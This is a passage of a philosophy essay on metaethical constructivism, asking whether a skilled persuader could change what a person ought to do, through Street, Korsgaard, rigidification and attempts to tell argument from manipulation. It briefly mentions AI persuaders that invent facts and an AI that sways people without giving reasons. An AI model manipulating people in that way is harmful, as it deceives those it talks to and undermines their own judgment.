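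The arguer could also remove a belief instead of changing the plan. Suppose he tells Clara, truthfully, that a rich foundation has praised the clinic and that its director has just bought a large house. She infers that the clinic no longer needs her, although it does. For Street, Clara's reason depends on the fact that the clinic will close, so she still has that reason and has made a mistake. But Schwartz and Velasco's definition of "ought" depends on what Clara believes, so taken literally, it implies that he has changed what she ought to do by misleading her. Their definition of "has reason to" avoids this, because it gives her a reason to do whatever makes something she values more probable, whether or not she knows it. A constructivist who wants to deny the arguer this power should make what Clara ought to do depend on the facts rather than on her beliefs about them.

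The strict definition also goes wrong if Clara's plans conflict. Halfway through the year, she might still plan to keep the clinic open but also plan to spend the same money on a boat. Both plans can't succeed in any world, so it is trivially true that she does everything in every world where they both succeed. By the definition, she then ought to do everything. The problem of emptiness arises again, this time for a single confused person.

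Schwartz and Velasco also offer a looser version that avoids this. It ranks Clara's options by how well they satisfy her attitudes, and she ought to do whatever all the top-ranked options have in common. If giving and sailing tie, she ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular. They suggest, for example, ranking options by how many of her strong values each would satisfy. An arguer could easily exploit that ranking. Suppose three of Clara's strong values favour giving and two favour spending the money on herself, so she ought to give. Using only true descriptions, he can interest her in the cello and in old motorcycles. The count is then four to three against giving, though she cares about the clinic as much as ever.

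### When Clara is mistaken and when her reasons have changed

Street settles conflicts between judgments by their depth instead of by counting them. *Applications in Metaethics*, a Harvard course handout (2013), illustrates her rule with Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. Unknown to Beth, the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic, so her two judgments can't both be true. Street gives priority to the judgment that is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how close it is to the centre of her web of judgments. On this rule, Beth presumably ought to leave the chili.

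This rule lets a Humean distinguish two things the arguer might have done. He might have persuaded Clara of the theory that people have reason to do only what benefits themselves. She now calls herself an egoist, but she still lies awake when the clinic runs short of medicine, and she would be ashamed to tell her daughter that she had stopped giving. Her concern for the patients is stronger than her attachment to the theory and connects with far more of her life. So she has misjudged what her deeper values entail, and she still ought to give.

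Or he might have worked on the concern itself, by truthfully reminding Clara how little thanks she had received, how many of her own hopes she had put off and how few years she had left. Her concern would have faded until she felt nothing when she read about the patients, and she would have had no deeper value that conflicted with her new way of life. On Street's view, Clara's reasons would really have changed, and she would be right that she had no reason to give.

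These two cases differ only in degree. At some point in the year, Clara's concern for the patients becomes shallower than her attachment to her own comfort. "I ought to keep the money" is false the day before and true the day after, though nothing has changed at the clinic. For some of the time, there may be no answer to whether she ought to keep it, because one concern can be stronger while the other is more central, and the rule doesn't say how to weigh strength against centrality.

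The handout also objects that the rule isn't part of what it means to value something. Street replies that we are asking about this agent's reasons, and that an agent is in an important sense identical with her strongest and most central values. But the claim that someone's reasons depend on who she is in this sense is itself substantive. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, likewise argues that Street's theory needs the substantive normative assumptions it was meant to avoid. The objection matters for Clara because a rule favouring her longest-held values, for example, would give a different answer about her.

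### Changing what counts as a mistake

A person can also go wrong by failing to imagine an alternative. Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) describes Laura, who orders bluefin tuna because her parents always did. It has never occurred to her that she might have a reason not to. If Laura values being imaginative about her reasons, she may already be mistaken by her own standards before the thought occurs to her.

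The arguer can use this idea too. He can tell Clara that in twenty years of giving she never really imagined living for herself, and that if she had, she would have chosen it. He would say he has corrected an old mistake. He is right if her original values already favoured egoism once she pictured it vividly, but not if picturing it gave her new values, and either would probably feel like a discovery to Clara.

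Hopster assumes that Laura's own standpoint gives her reason to be informed and imaginative. That is plausible for most people, but an arguer might remove that reason. If he first persuades Clara that she has no reason to dwell on distressing facts, her ignorance of the clinic's needs may no longer be a mistake on this version of the theory. Guardo points to something similar in Street's own work. Street is a constructivist about reasons for belief as well as reasons for action, so what counts as good evidence for someone also depends on her standpoint. Guardo imagines a believer who usually accepts what the evidence makes likely, but whose standpoint makes an exception for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed.

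If all standards of reasoning depend on a person's values in this way, an arguer could change both what Clara values and what follows from those values. Schwartz and Velasco's view rules out the second change. They deny that a rule such as taking the means to one's ends gets its authority from the agent's values or needs a further normative principle to support it. They hold that whether Clara's plans entail another plan is a fact about which possible worlds satisfy those plans. This fact doesn't depend on whether she accepts a rule of inference, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the reader accepts it.

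Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, considers constructivists who refuse to rely on any such plain facts and say that facts about what the construction would produce are themselves constructed, "all the way down". He argues that they face a version of Bertrand Russell's objection to coherence theories of truth. Russell pointed out that a false story about a bishop hanged for murder can belong to a coherent system of beliefs, so coherence alone can't distinguish the true system from the others. Hussain isn't sure that his version is fatal. But a constructivist worried about a controlling arguer has good reason to prefer Schwartz and Velasco's answer, because it leaves something the arguer cannot talk Clara out of.

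### Coherent egoists and coherent torturers

Philosophers call people with strange but perfectly consistent values *ideally coherent eccentrics*. The best known is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who values torturing people for fun and would still value it however much he learned or reflected. Street accepts that such a person is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture. Walden (2018) argues in *Practical Reason Not as Such* that if someone is indifferent to the suffering of others and can coherently and self-consciously stay that way, a Humean has no ground for saying that she nonetheless has a reason to ease it. This applies to people like the converted Clara.

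That counts heavily against the view, since most people think Caligula is making a moral mistake. A Humean can still say that everyone else has reason to stop him, and can question whether intuitions about such an alien creature deserve much weight. Hopster adds that ordinary people are less uniformly objectivist about morality than philosophers assume. In one experiment he discusses, people were asked whether at least one of two parties who disagreed about a moral question must be mistaken. Between 60% and 85% said yes about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, but only 15% did about abortion in the first three months. In another, people were more relativist when the person they were judging came from a more distant culture, and even more so when the judgment concerned aliens from outer space.

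Hopster concludes that moral objectivity comes in degrees. A moral judgment is more objective when it follows from a wider range of standpoints. Humans share an evolutionary history and many needs, so some judgments may follow from almost every human standpoint, even if they don't follow from Caligula's.

The controlling arguer makes this defence harder to accept. Clara was an ordinary generous person a year ago, unlike Caligula, whom we can easily set aside as someone nobody will ever meet. If the arguer can make her a coherent egoist, then a standpoint from which we have no reason to help strangers is not alien. An arguer with total control could presumably make her a coherent Caligula in the same way, though no experiment has come close to showing that anyone could do this.

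A Humean can reply that changed attitudes often change people's reasons. If a friend teaches Clara to love sailing, she gains a reason to buy a boat, and nobody accuses the friend of tampering with the truth. The Humean can argue that teaching her to stop loving strangers is no different. Critics will answer that moral reasons aren't supposed to depend on what a person happens to love, but Clara's case can't settle that dispute. Still, the Humean has to accept that her moral reasons can change even if the person who benefits from the change brought it about.

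### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Christine Korsgaard denies that Clara could be both an agent and a coherent egoist. According to Baker (2016), in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics*, Korsgaard's aim in *The Sources of Normativity* is to show that people who value anything incur moral obligations. Her argument, applied to Clara, runs roughly like this:

1. Clara can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire doesn't answer that question, so she needs a reason.
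2. She finds reasons by acting on principles, and her principles express descriptions under which she values herself, such as mother, engineer or sailor. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*.
3. Clara could give up most of these identities. But she can't give up all of them, because then she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
4. Her need for some practical identity doesn't come from being a sailor or a mother. It comes from being a creature that reflects on its desires and needs reasons to act, which Korsgaard calls her *humanity*.
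5. So whenever Clara treats one of her projects as a source of reasons, she implicitly treats her own humanity as valuable.
6. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives her reasons, it must also be able to give reasons to others, and theirs must be able to give reasons to her. She must therefore value everyone's humanity.

The converted Clara still spends her Saturdays on her boat and thinks she has good reason to. If the Kantian argument works, this commits her to valuing the patients at the clinic as fellow human beings. Her belief that their suffering gives her no reason to do anything is then false from her own standpoint, even though she finds no conflict when she looks for one. The arguer has made her worse at seeing her commitments, but more skill wouldn't let him change them. In Guardo's terms, some moral judgments would be true relative to every possible normative standpoint,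 including any that the arguer could give her.

He could try to get Clara to value nothing, and Baker agrees that Korsgaard has no answer to someone who values nothing. But this wouldn't make Clara an egoist, since an egoist values her own life. Baker also thinks that some people who do value things escape the obligations Korsgaard describes.

Clara will probably resist the sixth step. She can accept that her humanity is valuable to her, and that each patient's humanity is valuable to that patient, without seeing why the patients' humanity should matter to her. Korsgaard claims that reasons are public in the same way as meanings, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. She also asks what you would think if a stranger were tormenting you. You would dislike it, but you would also think that your pain gave him a reason to stop, and you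 could hardly deny that his pain would give you a reason to stop if you were tormenting him.

That describes most people well. But a thorough egoist might do everything she could to make the stranger stop without thinking that her pain gave *him* any reason to. If the arguer has removed Clara's resentment as well as her sympathy, she can consistently think this way. Korsgaard therefore has to show that Clara couldn't do so and still have reasons of her own, and the comparison with language is weak support for such a strong claim.

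### Why care about being an agent?

Even if all six steps are sound, Clara might ask why she should care. David Enoch raised this question in 2006 as an objection to theories that derive norms from what agency is. Chess players are subject to the rules of chess and aim to win, but this gives nobody a reason to play. Similarly, Clara could perhaps decline to be an agent and instead be a *shmagent*, a creature much like an agent but without the commitments that Korsgaard finds in agency.

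Korsgaard's defenders often answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. As Leffler (2024) explains in *Rationality, Shmationality*, if Clara asks whether she has reason to be an agent, she is already deliberating, and if she decides to stop, she exercises her agency in deciding. She therefore can't reject the rules of agency from outside it. Enoch was not satisfied, because being unable to leave a game doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to try to win it. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day might move his pieces correctly without caring about checkmate.

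Leffler also objects that the reply applies only to creatures who are already agents in Korsgaard's sense, and there could be intelligent creatures who never were. He imagines Martians whose beliefs and desires cause their movements, but who have no built-in commitment to Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that one could will as universal law. They reflect on what they do, prefer some options to others, and appear to act for reasons. They seem as fit as we are to take part in our moral practices, yet Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to them.

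If Korsgaard is right about human agency, she can say that Clara is not a Martian and that the argument still applies to her. But then the moral requirement depends on how human minds happen to work, not on what any reflective creature must accept. The arguer could try to change how Clara's mind works. If he could give her a mind like a Martian's, she would still plan her weekends and weigh her options, but the requirement would no longer apply to her. The Kantian would then be in the same position as the Humean, although the arguer's task would be much harder.

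Other defenders say that being an agent is valuable, which would give Clara a reason to prefer it. Leffler replies that this value may support a shmagent's commitments equally well or better. Suppose commitment to the categorical imperative is valuable because it makes people happier, but the imperative forbids lying, and every Tuesday a murderer comes to your door to ask whether your friend is inside. You would do better to follow the imperative every day except Tuesday. On Korsgaard's account, someone committed to the version with that exception isn't a full agent. So to show that agency is better than all the similar alternatives, the defender needs a value that favours exactly Kant's principle, and it isn't clear what that could be.

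Street is also somewhat vulnerable to this line of attack, since she too relies on a claim about what valuing involves. She thinks nobody could judge, in full awareness, that they have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that only a plane will get them there, and that they have no reason at all to take a plane. Someone who said all this wouldn't be making the first judgment. Leffler describes creatures whose rule for taking the means to their ends lapses at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. But Street assumes much less about agency than Korsgaard does, and an arguer who could break only the link between Clara's ends and the means to them would leave her unable to pursue her own interests, let alone his.

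### How much the Kantian argument would settle

Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds and Clara must value the patients' humanity, it isn't obvious that she must give a tenth of her income. She might value their humanity by giving a hundredth, voting for more foreign aid, or only never harming or deceiving them. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, argues that Kantian procedures leave too much undecided in this way. On abortion, for instance, both sides can often claim that any reasonable person should accept their reasons. The demand for reasons that everyone could accept then makes the dispute more abstract without ending it.

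The Kantian argument may therefore protect only a minimum. The arguer can't make it true that Clara may treat the patients as mere things. But if the argument leaves open whether she owes them a tenth or a hundredth, an arguer who works for a yacht dealer may be able to get what he wants by moving her from a tenth to a hundredth, without leading her into any error that a Kantian could identify.

Maclure is a Humean, and he thinks Street's account would also leave too much undecided without a method for hard cases, so he proposes reflective equilibrium. The simulations of that method often reached more than one endpoint from the same starting point, so it may not remove the indeterminacy. But Maclure stresses that people create moral norms together, over a long history of disagreement and demands for justice. No single person can make everyone else give up the norm that human beings have equal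 dignity, though widespread and forceful criticism can change such norms. If Clara's obligations depend on shared norms of this kind, the arguer can't cancel them by converting her alone and would have to convert most of her society.

Walden looks for a middle way between Street and Korsgaard in the psychology of the individual. He points to habits of mind that people absorb from their culture, such as a code of honour or the practice of queuing. Someone who has learned to queue sees a line of people as something to wait in, and barely thinks of walking past it. Like the grammar of a particular language, these habits are contingent, but a person can't drop them just because someone gives her an argument. Walden proposes that they help determine which normative judgments are correct for her.

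If Walden is right, some truths about what Clara ought to do are contingent but hard for an arguer to change, because the arguer would have to retrain how she sees situations as well as change her mind. That might give her considerable protection. But how hard a habit is to remove depends little on whether it is good. Walden's example is a man whose code of honour leads him to challenge someone to a duel over an insult, and this man would be just as well protected against anyone who tried to talk him out of it.

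### Before the conversations and after them

If Clara hears about the arguer before she meets him, a Humean can give her firm advice. She plans to go on helping the patients, and she has good evidence that talking to this man would end that. In Schwartz and Velasco's terms, her attitudes entail the plan to stay away from him, unless she cares more about being open to every argument. She could also bind herself, for instance by signing the next ten years of donations over to a trust. Street noticed the same kind of conflict in Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses her point that, if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. Clara would likewise be using the trust against the egoist she might become, and the Humean can't tell her that the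 egoist would be wrong to resent it.

After the conversations, the Humean can ask Clara to check whether she has her facts right about the clinic, and whether she really feels nothing for the patients or has only learned to say so. Many real conversions would probably fail this test, because old values rarely disappear completely. If Clara passes, the Humean has no further grounds for disputing what she has reason to do, unless the truth is tied to the values she held before the conversations. Otherwise, the Humean must accept that what is true for the egoist differs from what was true for the altruist. Other people can still condemn her and try to win her back, perhaps for excellent reasons that Clara does not share.

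A Kantian can tell the altruist beforehand that no conversation will cancel what she owes the patients as human beings. That is little comfort if she is about to lose the ability to see that she owes it, so she has as much reason to avoid the arguer as the Humean thinks she has. The Kantian, unlike the Humean, can also tell the egoist that she is wrong, and that her Saturdays on the boat commit her to more than she admits. The arguer will presumably have told her about Enoch's objection, but if Clara is persuaded anyway, she will agree that she owes the patients something. She may still keep nearly all of the tenth.

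## Fixing the standard to attitudes held before the persuasion

A Humean could still call the converted Clara mistaken if the truth depended on the values she held before she met the arguer. Some philosophers build a similar dependence into the meaning of moral words. On their view, "right" refers to what we would endorse as we actually are now, so someone who changes us later doesn't change what is right.

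This move is called *rigidification*, and it relies largely on the word "actually". In "Clara could have been taller than she actually is", the word refers to her real height, even though we are imagining her with a different one. A rigidified account likewise uses our real attitudes, even when we imagine people with different ones. A *flexible* account uses whatever attitudes people have in the imagined situation.

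### Two speakers and two dogfights

Suppose a promoter spends a year persuading a town to accept dogfighting. In January, ideal deliberation would lead the residents to condemn it, but by December their attitudes have changed so much that ideal deliberation would lead them to approve. The table shows whether the sentence "that dogfight is wrong" is true, depending on when a resident says it and when the fight takes place.

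| Speaker | Dogfight | Flexible account | Rigidified account |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | True | True |
| January | December | False | True |
| December | January | True | False |
| December | December | False | False |

On the flexible account, only the date of the fight matters, so the promoter makes December's fights permissible, and even a January resident who foresees his success has to agree. The rigidified account uses the date of the speaker instead, so a January resident who says that December's fights will be wrong is correct even if the promoter succeeds.

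Flexible accounts suit some subjects. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, thinks *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if our sense of humour changed so much that the show no longer amused us. He believes goodness works the same way. A friend told him a lie that he would value on reflection, but the lie would not have been good if he had been stricter about lying. That is plausible for a harmless lie, but much less so for cruelty. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines that a change in the atmosphere makes people approve of torture for fun, and thinks it would be crazy to conclude that such torture had become permissible.

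Lewis's definition of value could be read either way, since its "we" could mean people as they are or as they might have been. López de Sa reads him as flexible, while Vallentyne counts him as a rigidifier, along with Mark Johnston, who wrote for the same symposium.

### The pill

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a rigidified theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. The article describes a pill that makes people think it is right to secretly murder twelve-year-olds. On a flexible account, where the moral standard changes with people's attitudes, someone offered the pill could reason that it would make her a murderer but would also make the murders all right, so she might as well take it.

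Yudkowsky's theory blocks this reasoning. It holds that "right", for a person at a given moment, refers to whatever her mind at that moment would arrive at with more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of itself. The pill can't change that result, just as a pill that makes someone see an extra apple on a table doesn't put one there. The pill only makes her want to do something other than what is right.

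She can also be wrong without taking any pill, just as she can miscount apples. For example, a man who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea if someone explained to him what revenge does to societies in the long run. If so, revenge was wrong for him even while he wanted it. Yudkowsky therefore holds the reflecting mind fixed, but not its current opinions.

López de Sa objects that rigidification breaks the connection between value and motivation. He thinks it is part of the concept of goodness that we would want what is good if we reflected properly and weren't weak-willed. But someone who had taken the pill could reflect as well as anyone and still feel no inclination to spare the children. Arbital accepts this, holding that a machine that cares only about making paperclips can ignore morality without making any error in reasoning, and that moral arguments need not move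 it. This won't satisfy people who adopted idealizing subjectivism because they thought a person's values must be able to move her.

### Whether the attitudes still make anything wrong

Vallentyne argues that rigidification also changes what kind of theory this is. He compares "wrong" with "water". We can use what flows in our rivers to pick out H₂O. "Water" then refers to H₂O everywhere, so if some other liquid had filled the rivers, it would not have been water. Similarly, we might use our disapproval to pick out a feature of actions, such as causing needless suffering. Wrongness would then be that feature, and actions that had it would be wrong whether or not anyone disapproved. Our attitudes would explain why "wrong" refers to that feature, but they wouldn't make the actions wrong.

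López de Sa reports a related point that Johnston makes about Neptune. Once we rigidify, it is necessarily true that Neptune is the planet that actually disturbs the orbit of Uranus. Johnston calls this kind of necessity superficial, since Neptune could have existed without disturbing anything.

A constitutive theorist who rigidifies may therefore have moved towards the tracking reading, on which the arguer can't change what is true. But Vallentyne assumes that, under the specified conditions, people respond to features of the action and not just to their surroundings. A controlling arguer could make that assumption false. If the January residents would condemn a dogfight after one series of arguments and approve of the same dogfight after another, no feature of the fight alone explains their verdict. Their disapproval then can't pick out a feature for "wrong" to refer to, just as nobody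 could define "water" by pointing to a river if its contents changed with each visitor.

### The start state and the route

The verdict that ideal deliberation reaches depends on the start state and the route taken from it. On a flexible account, the promoter can change the verdict on December's dogfights by changing the start state, as he spent the year doing. Rigidification prevents this by always using the January start state. It also defeats the adviser who changes a person's start state in advance.

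But rigidification doesn't determine r. If the January residents' ideal deliberation includes hearing the promoter, he may be able to lead it from the January start state to approval of dogfighting without first changing anyone's actual attitudes. The phrase "as we actually are" specifies who deliberates, but not what they hear or in what order.

The theorist could also try to fix the route as the one the residents will actually take, but in this town that route includes the promoter's talks.

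Yudkowsky's theory does restrict how a person's views may change. It relies on conditions she would herself endorse for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change her mind. Arbital's example of something to exclude is a rotating spiral of pixels that effectively hacks the viewer's brain. Most people's standards would exclude the spiral, but they might not exclude a promoter who uses only valid arguments and carefully chooses their order.

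### The December residents can do the same

The December residents can fix the standard to their own attitudes. When they say that dogfighting isn't wrong, they are as correct by their standard as the January residents are by theirs.

Smith illustrates this problem with his dislike of people who constantly grin, which he would happily get rid of if someone gave him a method and a motive. His dislike of people who don't care about justice seems different. One explanation is that it extends to himself in imagined situations where he has stopped caring about justice, so he can't calmly consider giving it up. Smith credits suggestions of this kind to Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone in 1980, and to an earlier paper of his own, which he corrects. He now finds the explanation unsatisfying, because in one of those imagined situations he cares only about himself and dislikes his actual self for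 not doing the same. Each self's dislike extends to the other, but both dislikes still look arbitrary.

The January and December residents may not even disagree. Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* says that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. But if "wrong" refers to each speaker's own standard, it works like "I" or "now", as Vallentyne points out. One person who says "I am hungry" doesn't contradict another who says "I am not". A January resident can truly say that the December residents act wrongly, but she can't say that their defence of dogfighting is false.

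A defender can reply that the January residents don't need a standard that everyone would accept. They have to decide whether to let the promoter into the town hall, and they can only use the standard they have. By that standard, the dogfights he would bring about are wrong. They know that the people he persuades would use "wrong" differently, but that doesn't give them a reason to let him in, just as a plan to start calling arsenic "food" doesn't give anyone a reason to eat it.

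This is a good answer to the practical question of what to do in January. It doesn't answer Smith, because the residents could have defended the December attitudes in the same way if they had grown up with them.

Vallentyne mentions a way to restore the disagreement but doesn't explore it. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, a name gets its reference at something like a baptism, and later speakers inherit it. If "wrong" works like this, the December residents have inherited the older standard, and what they say about dogfighting is false. But someone then has to decide whose use of the word counts as the baptism.

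### Why January?

The January attitudes may also be the product of persuasion. Suppose the town loved dogfighting until fifty years ago, when a preacher as skilful as the promoter turned people against it. Fixing the standard in January would keep the preacher's influence and exclude only the promoter's. If the standard were fixed before the preacher arrived, it would exclude both influences but might favour dogfighting. Going back to the first people who used moral words would give authority to the attitudes of a society that may have seen nothing wrong with slavery.

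Idealization may not remove the difference. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligent AI what to aim for, and their instructions presumably include glorious death in battle. That is a reason to extrapolate from their attitudes instead of obeying their instructions. But if the result depends on the attitudes they start with, the Greeks and the January residents may still end up with different standards.

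The defender can say that nobody has to choose a date. Anyone who asks what is right asks it with the attitudes she has at the time, and the existence of other moments doesn't make the present arbitrary for her. Her attitudes also aren't discredited by the fact that somebody once persuaded her to adopt them. People learn most of their values from others, and a constitutive theorist never needed values free of outside influence. In many cases the date won't matter, because deliberation from the attitudes of any recent year would lead to the same verdict.

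That explains why a person may use her present attitudes, but it gives her little protection against slow persuasion. Suppose a resident's opposition to dogfighting, measured from 0 to 1, starts at 0.8, and the promoter lowers it by 0.002 a day. After 300 days it is 0.2. Her standard barely changes from one day to the next, but by the end it favours the promoter.

She could protect herself by committing in advance to her January standard. But this would also rule out changes she might welcome, such as a friendship that taught her to care about people she used to look down on, unless ideal deliberation from her January attitudes would also have led her to care about them.

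### Present mistakes about how to reflect

A standard based on people's present attitudes will probably also include their attitudes towards reflection, such as views on how much consistency matters, whose advice to trust and when to stop thinking. If these attitudes determine the ideal procedure, the procedure can correct a person's other attitudes, but nothing can correct these.

For example, a resident might believe that good people settle their convictions at twenty and never listen to objections afterwards. Her ideal deliberation would then end at twenty, and the account would have to treat her convictions at that age as true for her. Replying that she wouldn't want to reflect this way if she thought more carefully appeals to a better way of thinking than the one she endorses, and the account would then have to explain what makes it better.

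People also judge methods by their results. Someone who values consistency above everything might find that it requires her to stop caring about distant strangers, and conclude that she had valued consistency too much. If her present view of consistency were beyond criticism, she couldn't make this correction. It is also hard to see why that view should take priority over her concern for strangers, since both are simply attitudes she holds.

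The defender should answer that the account holds fixed a person's whole start state, including her willingness to change her methods, rather than the methods themselves. A constitution can similarly contain rules for its own amendment. Suppose a resident relies on her pastor for moral advice but would stop if she learned that the promoter was paying him. If the promoter is paying him, her present attitudes already imply that relying on him is a mistake.

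This reply allows a lot of correction, though it doesn't help the woman who stopped listening at twenty if nothing in her attitudes would ever make her reconsider. It also lets the promoter start by changing the residents' methods. Before he mentions dogs, he can persuade them that disgust is a poor guide to morality and respect for tradition a good one, and they will then judge dogfighting by those methods. A theorist could stop him by requiring the residents to keep the methods they had in January, but they would also have to keep any mistakes in them.

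## Rules that separate argument from manipulation without moral terms

Holding the January attitudes fixed stops the promoter from changing who deliberates about dogfighting, but he can still choose what the deliberators hear. The simplest repair is to ban manipulation from ideal deliberation. Most people think persuasion differs from manipulation, and a theorist who could include that difference in the account might rule out the methods a controlling arguer depends on.

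The ban needs a definition of manipulation. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential definition treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone break what he takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. A theorist could use this definition without deciding what the norms are, because it refers only to the manipulator's view of them. But it also makes whether someone is manipulated depend on the speaker's sincerity. Suppose Clara gives a tenth of her income to a clinic abroad. An egoist who sincerely thinks she has no reason to give wouldn't be manipulating her if he talked her out of it, while an actor who read her the same words for a fee might be. It would be strange if what Clara owes the patients depended on whether the speaker was sincere.

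Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. *Interpersonal Manipulation* reports that counterexamples have seriously undermined this account. For instance, a nonreligious candidate might quote the Bible so that religious voters will think he shares their values. He manipulates the voters even though they reason well from what they believe about him.

A theorist could also admit only the "better argument", but evaluative words like "better" risk making the account circular. The safest rules are ones that a person with no moral views could apply.

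### A novel and a machine

An error-free novel that turns its readers into egoists is a hard test for rules that separate argument from manipulation without moral terms. Clara, an altruist, would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterward.

The other case is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to rank its pleasures above everything else, because it gives their brains very strong reward signals, though of the same kind they get from travel, good food or falling in love. Clara now cares more about her friends and the clinic than about pleasure, but after a week in the machine she would care most about going back.

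Because no independent truth settles which Clara is right, a rule has to determine whether the book and the machine belong in her ideal deliberation. The rule doesn't have to exclude both, but it should allow the ordinary ways people learn to care about things and make it harder for an arguer to choose where she ends up.

### True statements and valid steps

The most obvious rule forbids false statements and invalid reasoning. It would have stopped the AI persuaders from making up facts, but it excludes neither of the two cases. The novel is free of errors by stipulation, and the machine doesn't make any statements. (Read very strictly, the rule would exclude the novel for describing people who never existed, but then it would exclude *Middlemarch* as well.)

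The rule also excludes too much if "valid" means that the premises guarantee the conclusion, because many moral arguments work by analogy. One example argues from a duty to save a drowning child to a duty to help a distant one. That argument becomes valid if we add the premise that there is no morally relevant difference between the two children, but this premise is a moral claim. On a constitutive account, it is true only if ideal deliberation would endorse it, so nobody can check it before the deliberation is over. The ban on falsehoods can therefore apply only to non-moral claims, and the arguer may assert any moral premises he likes.

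Even if he sticks to non-moral facts, he can choose which of them Clara thinks about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists, among other everyday tactics, drawing someone's attention to something she fears about an option and making the fear worse. He can do this without saying anything false.

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, explain mathematically how a change of emphasis can change what someone prefers. In their model, options differ along several dimensions, but only the *salient* ones affect a person's preferences at a given time. They assume that she is indifferent between options that don't differ on any salient dimension. They also assume, roughly, that making another dimension salient changes her preference between two options only if the options differ on it. If at least three dimensions can matter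 to her, it follows that her preferences fit a simple sum:

utility of an option = the total of the values she gives to its position on each salient dimension

Suppose four considerations bear on whether Clara should give the money or keep it. The patients count for giving it, with a weight of 8. Her postponed plans (4), her security in old age (3) and help for her daughter (2) count for keeping it.

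| What Clara has in mind | For giving | For keeping | She prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients | 8 | 0 | Give |
| The patients, her plans, her old age | 8 | 7 | Give |
| All four considerations | 8 | 9 | Keep |
| Her plans and her old age | 0 | 7 | Keep |

Of the 16 possible combinations, seven favour giving, eight favour keeping, and the empty combination favours neither. An arguer who controls what is salient can therefore lead Clara to either answer without her learning or forgetting any facts. Dietrich and List describe a poor person who grows rich and stops caring how things affect the poor, though she still knows everything she used to know about poverty. They connect their model to what the political scientist William Riker called heresthetics, the art of manipulating voters by getting them to see their options along different dimensions.

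The theorist could require all the considerations to be salient together. With these four, Clara would keep the money whatever the arguer did. But a fifth true consideration, such as the example she sets for her colleagues, would reverse the result again if it had a weight of 2. Giving an opponent an equal chance to speak might help, but that would regulate who speaks without defining manipulation.

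### Influence that would have worked whatever its content

A theorist could exclude every influence that would have worked whatever its content. This rule depends on how an influence works instead of whether its claims are true. If an orator could have persuaded Clara of anything, what he actually said seems to have little to do with his success. The same is true of a pattern of pixels that could implant any belief. The rule would also exclude some deference to advisers, such as deference to the AI that persuaded people equally well without giving reasons.

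However, a constitutive theorist can't give the usual reason for such a rule. We distrust an orator who can convince people that two and two make five, because his success doesn't depend on the truth. If there is no independent truth about what Clara should value, we can't give that reason for distrusting an orator who changes her values.

The rule may also exclude many attachments that people value. Clara loves her home town, but she would have loved a different one if her parents had moved there. She would probably have loved any daughter she had. A defender can reply that such attachments depend partly on content, since people are less likely to love a family that mistreats them. But then content-independence comes in degrees, and the theorist has to find a threshold that excludes the orator without excluding Clara's love for her daughter.

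The novel passes this test easily because it influences readers through what it says about life, and a cookbook of the same length wouldn't make anyone an egoist. Whether the machine passes depends on what counts as its content. If the content is the bliss, the machine passes because users are responding to the bliss. But if the machine could make users rank staring at a wall above everything else by attaching the same reward signals to it, what they experience seems not to matter.

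A controlling arguer may also pass this test. He might have one argument for tithing and a different one against it, each of which works only because of its content. To catch him, the theorist would have to apply the test to speakers instead of arguments, and exclude anyone who could have persuaded Clara either way. That rule would forbid a champion debater from making an argument that a clumsier speaker would be allowed to make. Someone could also evade it by hiring two specialists, one who can argue only for tithing and one who can argue only against it. Both would pass, and whoever decided which of them Clara met would control her verdict.

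### Only facts, vivid and repeated

Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a much more detailed attempt at a neutral rule. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person must go over the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at a suitable time. Brandt bars the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in someone's values along with the facts. A desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive this process, and rational otherwise. In an essay in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), Brandt listed seven defects that such reflection can expose, including passing moods, generalising from abnormal cases and the suggestions of teachers.

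Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of a man who associated condensed milk with being cared for as a baby. He now craves it so much that he neglects his friends. If he keeps reminding himself that milk and care are different things, the craving may fade.

Brandt's rule would probably exclude the egoist novel as written, since few novels avoid evaluative language, but it would allow the novel's facts. An arguer could compile a dry report on how rarely donors are thanked and how many of their own plans they give up, and read it to Clara every morning.

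The rule also keeps Clara out of the machine, which works by reward and artificial feeling. But it may count as rational the desires of people who have already used the machine. Piper points out that Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire. On his account, someone's desire to drink himself into oblivion is rational if medical facts about alcohol don't weaken it. The desire to return to the machine could count as rational for the same reason. Sennett makes a similar objection about people who eat compulsively although they know the dangers. Brandt accepted that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that no information can remove them, and that they are therefore rational.

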